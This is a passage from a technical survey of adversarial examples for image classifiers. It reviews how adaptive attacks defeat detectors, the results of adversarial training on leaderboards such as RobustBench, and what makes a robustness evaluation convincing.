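| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% evaded, distortion 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | 80% of low-confidence attacks stop working | No extra distortion needed |

On CIFAR-10, attackers did not need to adapt to evade kernel density detection. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial image they could find, and the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time. A threshold that rejected the adversarial image would therefore usually reject the original too. Feinman and colleagues had found that attacks usually lowered the density, so the direction of the effect depends on the details of the experiment.

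Kernel density worked better on MNIST, where it caught the oblivious attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner first found an image that fooled the classifier, then kept adjusting it until its density was higher than that of half the training images. This raised the distortion by 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, and people could begin to notice the changes. Keeping the detector's data secret did not help, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training images succeeded with the same distortion.

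The detector with an extra class for attacks did much better against the oblivious attack than against one that targeted it. After training on attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, it detected 98.5% of new ones on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network. The search needed no new technique, since "attack" was just another class to avoid. It succeeded every time and increased distortion by only about 10%.

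The attack also worked without access to the defended network. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one protected network on each half and attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the other network 98% of the time, the same rate as between two unprotected networks, and needed only 4% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, this kind of detector performed poorly even against oblivious attacks, since catching 70% of them meant wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images.

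The detector that used the last principal components worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the image, leaving a border of pixels that are almost always zero. Ordinary attacks changed some of these pixels, and the changes showed up in the last components. CIFAR-10 images have no blank border, and the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on that dataset. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by changing only the earlier components.

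Dropout uncertainty came closest to withstanding Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Their first adaptive attack combined the classifier and detector into a single function, which had worked well against detectors trained on adversarial inputs. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs this produced. If they had stopped there, dropout would have looked like a fairly good defence against an informed attacker.

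The attempt failed because the uncertainty score depends on the softmax probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c could balance the score against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore stopped using the score. They sampled several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image to which every version gave the same wrong label, since uncertainty is low when the versions agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, which was still too small to see. They called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

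### Later re-evaluations

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences, including LID and PixelDefend, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defences make the gradient useless to the attacker, for instance by rounding pixel values, but adversarial images remain just as close to the originals as before. An attacker can often get around this by using a smooth approximation of the troublesome step when computing gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

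By 2020, many papers on defences included adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry tested thirteen such defences and circumvented all of them, mostly with simpler attacks aimed directly at each defence's weak point. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues addressed the attacker's problem of balancing the classifier against the detector. Their attack follows one gradient while stepping at right angles to the other, as in the 60° example, and it evaded four recent detectors.

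### Two adaptive tests from 2026

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, built a detector from three scores and then attacked it themselves. The scores are a version of the energy score, how close an image's features are to a class boundary, and how much flipping or cropping the image changes the classifier's output. The idea is that an attack that keeps one score normal will probably disturb another. Against ten oblivious attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than any of 15 existing detectors, but its averages were only between 0.62 and 0.72.

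For the adaptive test, they attacked 2,000 images per classifier, changing each pixel value by up to 4/255. At each of 40 steps, the attack combined the direction that most increased the classifier's error with the direction that most reduced the TriScore, and λ set the weight of the second. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, with the detection threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images.

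| Classifier | λ = 0 (oblivious) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight for each classifier, between 86% and 99% of images were both misclassified and undetected. This result is convincing because Gursoy and Mansard had no incentive to make their own detector look bad, and the attack was not especially strong. It made only one attempt per image and used an approximate gradient for one of the three scores, so a more determined attacker could only do better.

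The results depended heavily on the choice of weight. If Gursoy and Mansard had tried only λ = 2, they would have reported success rates between 18% and 31%, lower than the oblivious attack's rate for three of the four classifiers. At that weight, the attack was presumably optimised so strongly for looking ordinary that it often failed to change the label. A paper could accurately describe this as an adaptive attack with full access to the detector, and the defence would appear to have withstood it.

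The same attacked images got past five simpler detectors, including softmax confidence and ordinary energy, at least 99% of the time, even though nobody had optimised the images against them. Combining several scores seems to have added little protection here, perhaps because they all depend on the same classifier, which the attack had made confidently wrong.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested Mahalanobis distance against an unusual attack that makes a large, visible change to an image but keeps the classifier's original, correct label. In a pilot, five participants recognised only 9% of CIFAR-10 images after changes of about 12 in L2 distance. The classifier, a ResNet-18, still labelled all of them correctly with almost complete confidence.

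Softmax confidence and energy flagged none of these images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at a 5% false positive rate. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight of 0.001. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while every image kept its original label and the size of the change stayed almost the same. Only much larger weights made the attack less successful. At 0.05, for example, the share of images that kept their original label fell to 77%.

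Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector to different images, and it also caught none of the new attacks. An attacker who has the classifier therefore doesn't need the detector's exact parameters. Borji got the same result with several variants of the detector, including one that fits a separate Gaussian to each class.

Borji's experiment shows that an image most people can't recognise can still have ordinary features, which is a problem for any detector that treats distance in feature space as a measure of how strange an image is. The experiment does not measure how well Mahalanobis distance resists standard attacks, in which the attacker has to change the label without changing the image much. Borji's attacker had to change the image by at least a minimum amount, with no maximum, which probably left far more room to adjust the features.

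### Detectors that examine many inputs together

An attacker may find it harder to hide a group of adversarial images than a single one. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a batch of recent inputs with a stored set of clean images. It measures how widely the classifier's features spread across each set and how much each image's features vary under random noise. To set the threshold, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and records the differences that arise by chance. The detector raises an alarm when the real difference is larger than 95% of these, so at most about 5% of clean batches should trigger one.

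On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255, USAD detected batches of just ten oblivious attacks every time. Zhou and colleagues then designed attacks to increase the classifier's error while reducing the measured difference between the batch and the clean images. The table shows how often the test still raised an alarm, and each row names the measurement that the attack targeted.

| Measurement | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
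|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 19% | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 39% | 71% | 77% | 91% |
| Both (USAD) | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

These results are much better than those for single images. A plausible reason is that a large enough batch will reveal even a slight average difference between adversarial and clean images. Even if an attacker makes each image look acceptable, the whole group may still not look like a random sample.

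On batches of ten, the attack cut the spread measurement's detection rate from 100% to 19%, but it did far worse against the two measurements together. It may be impossible to keep both measurements normal at once. A possibility less favourable to the defence is that the combined score is only harder to optimise, as dropout uncertainty was in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. Zhou and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack, so a serious independent attempt to break USAD would be more informative.

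Attackers can also hide their images among those of ordinary users. Zhou and colleagues tested this with oblivious attacks in batches of 50 images. USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 40% of the images were attacks, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. If an attacker needs only one successful image, attacks could make up much less than 20% of a batch.

False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose that 100,000 images arrive in batches of 20, and 100 of them are consecutive attacks that fill five batches. Even if the test catches all five, it will also flag about 250 of the 4,995 clean batches, so only about 2% of alarms will be real. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could trigger more alarms because the test only checks whether the batch differs from the stored images. Zhou and colleagues suggest using an alarm to trigger other defences or a human inspection, which seems more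 realistic than rejecting the whole batch.

Stateful detectors record earlier queries and look for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial image. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to submit many slightly different versions of the same image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that two common attacks of this kind need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries when there is no defence.

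Blacklight, an earlier stateful detector, rounds the pixel values, divides them into short windows and stores a compact code, or hash, for some of them. It flags a new query if many of its codes match those of an earlier one. This catches attacks well but also flags other series of similar pictures. In one test, Blacklight's default settings flagged 96 of 100 harmless sequences from fixed cameras.

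Lee, Fang and Chang add a second check to reduce these false alarms. Once their detector finds a series of similar images, it tests whether the probability of the first image's class is correlated from one query to the next. In an attack, each new query depends on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. The detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 100 camera sequences, although one might expect the probability to drift across video frames too.

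Attackers have already adapted to stateful detection. OARS (Feng et al., 2023) first sends test queries to find how different two images must be to avoid an alarm, then runs an existing attack with changes at least that large. Lee, Fang and Chang evade Blacklight more simply, by altering one pixel in every window enough to change its rounded value. The codes then no longer match, although the picture looks almost the same.

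They tested their own detector with two versions of OARS, on 20 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet. Neither version produced an adversarial image within 50,000 queries. The same attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet images but on none of the CIFAR-10 images, so only the ImageNet results show an improvement.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). OARS also targets only the similarity check. An attacker who knew about the drift check could try to defeat that too, perhaps by sending some queries in random order.

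A more basic limit of stateful detection is that some attackers don't need to query the defender's system while they search for an adversarial image. Someone who has the classifier's parameters can run the whole search privately and submit only the finished image. Someone who trains a good enough substitute can do the same, although the resulting images may not fool the defender's classifier. Forcing attackers to rely on substitutes may still be worthwhile for a company that keeps its model private.

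### What a convincing test requires

Detectors need to be tested against strong attacks, even when those attacks aren't adapted to them. The network that reads hidden layers detected 99% of gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, still without targeting the detector, its detection rate fell to 81% with 28% false positives. They therefore recommend testing against the strongest known iterative attacks and using the simple ones only as a first check.

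The adaptive attack then needs as much care as the defence. TriScore's results show why testers should try many weights, and the dropout case shows why they should try more than one objective. An adaptive attack that does worse than an oblivious one is not working properly. Testers can also check the attack by removing the limit on how much the image can change. The attacker could then replace a panda with a real photograph of a gibbon, which the classifier should label "gibbon" and the detector should usually accept. If the attack still fails often, the search is weak, and testers can conclude little about the defence from the attack's failures under a small limit.

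Testers also have to measure false positives on images they did not use to build the detector. In Borji's experiments, a Mahalanobis detector with a separate Gaussian for each class appeared to resist the adaptive attack. But its threshold was set on the same images used to fit the Gaussians, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new images. With a properly chosen threshold, it caught none of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and testing on more than MNIST.

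Who runs the test also matters. Readers have little reason to doubt designers who report breaking their own detector, as Gursoy and Mansard did, but designers who report that an attack failed may have stopped looking too early, even if they were honest. Other researchers can check such a result much more easily if they have the code. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten defences in their 2017 study, even after contacting the authors, and had to rebuild those defences themselves.

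## Adversarial training on images: procedure, robustness gained and accuracy lost

Adversarial training has held up far better against informed attackers than the detectors in the previous section. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the main public leaderboard gets 74% of images right when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, while an ordinary network gets none right. Adversarial training requires much more computation, however, and reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

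### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version of adversarial training that most later work builds on. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the network's error on an image x with true label y, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as every change of at most ε per pixel. The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most damaging change. The minimum is the defender's problem, which is to choose parameters that keep the error low even after that change. If the error is small for every change in S, no attack within the budget can succeed.

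The attacker's problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. The classifier computes a score w·x and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign. The margin, y(w·x), where y is the true label, is positive when the prediction is right. The worst change moves each pixel by ε, opposite to the sign of its weight if the label is +1 and in the same direction as the sign if the label is −1. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

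A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) has a margin of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 on the input (0.5, −0.2) with label +1. Changing each coordinate of the input by at most ε can lower the margin by up to 3ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.3 at ε = 0.3, where the prediction stays correct, and −0.3 at ε = 0.5, where it becomes wrong.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD). This is essentially the basic iterative method described earlier, started from a random point within the budget. The training loop is:

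1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Move each image several small steps in the direction that increases the current network's error. After each step, bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.
3. Update the network's parameters to reduce its error on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, and compute new attacks from the original images each time.

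On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst change to the image depends on the network's parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the error on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

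The defender has to compute new attacks each time because the parameters keep changing. In the linear example, the worst change at ε = 0.3 moves the input to (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is 0.3. Suppose the defender stores this point and trains on it until the weights become (2, 1). The margin at the stored point rises to 0.5, but the worst change for the new weights moves the original input to (0.2, −0.5), where the margin is −0.1, so the classifier has become easier to fool.

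Training on new attacks does not help much if the attacks are weak. Many earlier defenders trained on the one-step gradient-sign attack, which finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier but not for a network whose error is nonlinear within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks overfitted to this attack, had no robustness against PGD and did poorly on ordinary images. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to handle only those. At small budgets the error is closer to linear, so the one-step attack is reasonable to train on.

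Testing only against weak attacks can also overstate a model's robustness. An earlier paper by Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1, but tested only the one-step attack. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

PGD could also miss the worst change. To check this, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final errors clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated, more damaging changes might exist.

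Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Its accuracy was 64.2% against seven-step attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network. Robust training also needed larger networks. Some small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples.

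### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so results from two papers are comparable only if their attacks are equally strong. Most researchers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's designers, Croce and Hein, retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

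The choice of attack can still change which defence looks better. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using PGD, some with extra modules that adjust the network's internal activity. The table compares the basic network with versions that add an older module, CIFS, or their own module, A3.

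| Network | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

Under PGD, CIFS seems to add about two points of robustness, but under AutoAttack it makes the network slightly worse. A3's advantage shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.

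RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models mainly by how well they withstand AutoAttack. It generally accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The third rule would probably exclude PixelDefend, which searches for a more probable image before classifying.

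With these restrictions, Croce and colleagues think a fixed set of attacks is usually accurate enough. They also invite others to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the first-place model. It correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% of those attacked at 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024), a rival entry, shows why the adaptive attacks matter. It takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations in its features around their mean. This appeared to set new records under AutoAttack. RobustBench now gives lower figures for these models, and at least two of those figures come from attacks that use the smooth approximation described in the previous section.

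| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain becomes a small loss. The robustness of the underlying adversarially trained networks held up much better. For example, a newer attack on CIFAR-100 lowered the original network's robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%. These networks lost at most a few percentage points, whereas detectors that failed against adaptive attacks usually failed almost completely.

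Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily but slowly. Among the models that RobustBench offers for download, the best from 2019 reaches 59.5%, the best from 2020 reaches 65.9% and the best from 2023 reaches 71.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Either progress has stalled since then or researchers have stopped submitting to the leaderboard.

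### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up accuracies under ordinary training for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average gaps in clean accuracy as percentage points. An exact match compares the robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, and the last column compares it with the best ordinary classifier of any kind. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

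| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, exact matches (number) | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 (41) | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 (9) | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 (10) | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 (30) | −17.9 |

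Bunzel had to use a related architecture for some matches. Including these approximate matches changes the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 to −7.6 and the CIFAR-100 gap to −17.5. The exact matches are more reliable, but CIFAR-100 has few of them.

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The leading model's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary network that RobustBench uses for comparison. That gap probably understates the accuracy lost, because the robust model is larger and trained on hundreds of millions of additional images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages might well exceed 94.78%.

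Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a defender counts all errors equally and that every attack fools the ordinary network. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the robust network makes fewer errors when

p > g / (r + g)

where g is its loss of clean accuracy and r its robust accuracy. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, g was 7.9 points and r was 45.8%, so attacks had to make up at least 15% of inputs. For the current leader, compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, the figure is 1.5%. If one compares it with the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%, the figure is 7.3%.

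Most systems probably see fewer attacks than that. Adversarial training can still make sense for them if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the threshold for the current leader falls from 1.5% to about 0.015%.

### Data, computation and the limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues report that each training step requires about nine times as much computation when training on ten-step attacks as in ordinary training. Robust networks also benefit from far more images than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. The leading model used 300 million images from a generative model.

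To find out how far more resources would help, they trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the training objective's loss on test images, which combines clean and attacked performance, N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, B, α and β are constants, and E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

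According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good. By this standard, the network that held the previous record was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, with the same amount of computation. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network.

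At larger scales, they predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. They also put the human level at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their best model needed. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone will not soon solve even this small benchmark.

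The test itself may account for part of the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong and asked three people from their own team and GPT-4 to classify them. They called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, apparently because the attack had changed the image into a recognisable picture of something else. Many of the others showed no clear object, and a classifier must guess at these unless its training includes an option to reject.

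On 32 × 32 images, a change of 8/255 per pixel is sometimes enough to change what people see, at least when the attacker optimises it against a robust network. This weakens the usual reason for a perturbation budget, that a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. Attacks on ordinary networks seem to fool people less often than attacks on robust ones, which suggests that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people also use.

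Removing the invalid images raises the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human participants averaged 90.5% on the full test set, assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but it is weak evidence that the ceiling is correct, because there were only three participants and the attacks targeted the network. Images optimised against people might lower their score further.

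### Training for one kind of change and facing another

The set S in the training objective determines which changes a network learns to resist, and training against one kind of change can make the network less resistant to another. Suppose an input has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.1 each. One attacker can change every feature by 0.2, and another can change any single feature by 1.5. The table shows the margins of three linear classifiers.

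| Weights | No attack | Every feature changed by 0.2 | One feature changed by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the strong feature | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 on each weak feature | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on the strong feature, 0.04 on each weak one | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The first attack lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the weights, so training against it favours the first classifier, which the second attack can fool. Training against both attacks could lead to the third classifier, which withstands both, but either would succeed with a slightly larger budget.

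Robustness can also stop near the limits used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when attacks went slightly above that budget. It kept considerable accuracy against PGD attacks limited by L2 distance, although it had not been trained on them.

Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog isn't an attack, but it alters an image differently from the pixel changes those three networks were trained to resist. It is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on average across the collection of noise, blur and weather effects that includes fog.

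In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied visible changes to images, including semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with such patterns on half of the training images. The networks became more resistant to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns in new colours. In a test with ten easily distinguished classes, six people averaged more than 93% accuracy even with the most opaque patterns.

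They also tested 36 existing image models on six groups of changes, with no limit on the size of the changes. Models trained on more images were slightly harder to fool. The fitted line predicts that attacks succeed 36% of the time on a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% on one trained on 22 billion. Attacks succeeded 13 percentage points less often on models with ten times as many parameters, but larger models also tended to have more training data. The tests used oblivious attacks, so they do not show how these models would perform against an attacker who optimised the changes.

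The broadest comparison is MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues (2023). As Talluri describes it, they tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type and strength for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This worst case depends heavily on the strongest settings in the test, since a large enough change can defeat any classifier. Talluri also tested leading models with several kinds of perturbation and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, so a defender who looks only at the average can miss a serious weakness.

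### Adding new kinds of attack later

Training against every kind of change from the start takes a lot of computation, and the defender may not know which kinds to include. In continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, the defender instead updates the model as new types of attack appear. The main danger is that learning to resist a new type will undo resistance to the old ones. To reduce this risk, Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the network's logits during training.

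Talluri reports tests on more than 100 combinations of attacks, in which the method helped models keep their earlier robustness. All the attacks came from a list fixed in advance, so the experiments did not test how the method handles a new type of attack. The method gives no guarantee against new types, and someone has to discover one before training on it can begin.

Adversarial training is similar to patching, but each update covers more than a patch for one discovered attack. The 2019 model scored 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which came out a year later, so its robustness extends to search methods that did not exist when it was trained. That robustness is much less general when the attacker can make a different kind of change to the image.

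## Experiments that combine detection, rejection, purification and adversarial training

Detectors mostly fail against attackers who target them, and adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Several groups have therefore combined the two, or have used a model of ordinary images to clean up an input before classifying it. The combinations resist attacks better than detectors alone. In experiments that measure each part's contribution separately, most of the gain against attackers who know the defense comes from adversarial training. Rejection helps mainly against kinds of change absent from training.

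### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector h_k for each class k. The gibbon detector, for example, should accept real gibbons and reject everything else, even after an attacker has altered a panda to raise the detector's score. Its training minimises

E_{x not in k}[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_{x in k}[ L(h_k(x), 1) ]

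where L is the detector's error, 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The maximum is the same search for the worst change as in ordinary adversarial training, but it applies only to images from other classes.

Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The generative system uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. They interpret the score as the logarithm of an unnormalised density for the class. When they altered random noise to raise a detector's score, they got recognisable pictures of the class, which gives some support to this interpretation.

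In their own tests, attacks needed an average L2 change of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 to evade the generative system. Carlini and Wagner had needed 3.68 and 1.1 to evade dropout uncertainty. Stronger attacks made little difference. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack steps from 20 to 500 lowered the first detector's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.920.

Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) independently tested this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked the released CIFAR-10 detectors, which they had expected to be robust, and found a flaw in the original attack on the integrated system. Once the classifier was wrong, that attack raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, but only the detector for the class the classifier had chosen mattered. For example, the attack might raise the cat detector's score when the classifier's answer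 was "gibbon". They instead picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier choose it, and then raised the score of that class's detector.

With changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the new attack cut the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A similar attack cut the generative system's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues think their figures are close to the true values. However, Yin and colleagues' detectors had passed the same kind of check, because extra steps do not help an attack that optimizes the wrong objective.

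Ten adversarially trained detectors with an option to reject did worse than one adversarially trained classifier, Mądry and colleagues' network, which kept 45.8% accuracy under a comparable attack. The experiment can't separate the effect of density from the effect of training on attacks, because these detectors learn their density from the attacks.

### A second network that checks the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its predictions. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a low probability, the system rejects the image. A separate threshold for each class keeps false positives near 5%.

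The training attacks look for an image u, close to an original with label y, that minimises

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where ℓ is the classification error and r is a wrong label chosen in advance. The first term makes the classifier answer r, and the second makes the verifier lose the true label. G measures how far the classifier's internal activity is from a "signature", the pattern that ordinary images of class r produce. The verifier then learns to give the original label to these images, while staying close to the classifier's probabilities on unaltered ones.

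The signatures are a simple model of ordinary data, so removing them shows what such a model adds to training on attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks that target each detector and use changes of up to 8/255. For attacks that fooled the classifier, the last column gives the share that the detector accepted.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with signatures | 0.791 | 57.2% |
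| Verifier without signatures | 0.832 | 51.1% |
| Verifier without training on attacks aimed at it | 0.010 | 99.8% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.006 | 100% |

The third row comes from a separate run, in which the full verifier accepted 53.8% of attacks. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from training on attacks. The signatures made detection slightly worse, though they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

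The verifier misses more than half of the attacks, and at a 1% false positive rate it detects only 21.5% of them. Each attack aimed at a single wrong label fixed in advance, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label should succeed more often. The protection looks no stronger than that of adversarial training alone, but the arrangement may preserve clean accuracy. The classifier labels 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the system flags 5.6%, so the system accepts and correctly labels at least 87%. The verifier alone, used as a classifier, would label 86% correctly.

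On two of the three datasets, the verifier was poor at rejecting another kind of attack, limited by L2 distance. With an L2 budget of 3, it accepted 95.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10, which has larger images. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7, so a budget of 3 goes well beyond anything in training. The same change to a full-size STL-10 image gives a distance of 5.2, which is more than the budget.

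All of these results come from the designers' own November 2026 paper. Three L∞ attacks gave almost identical figures, which is mildly reassuring, but all three optimise much the same objective. Changing the attack's objective was enough to defeat Yin and colleagues' detectors.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

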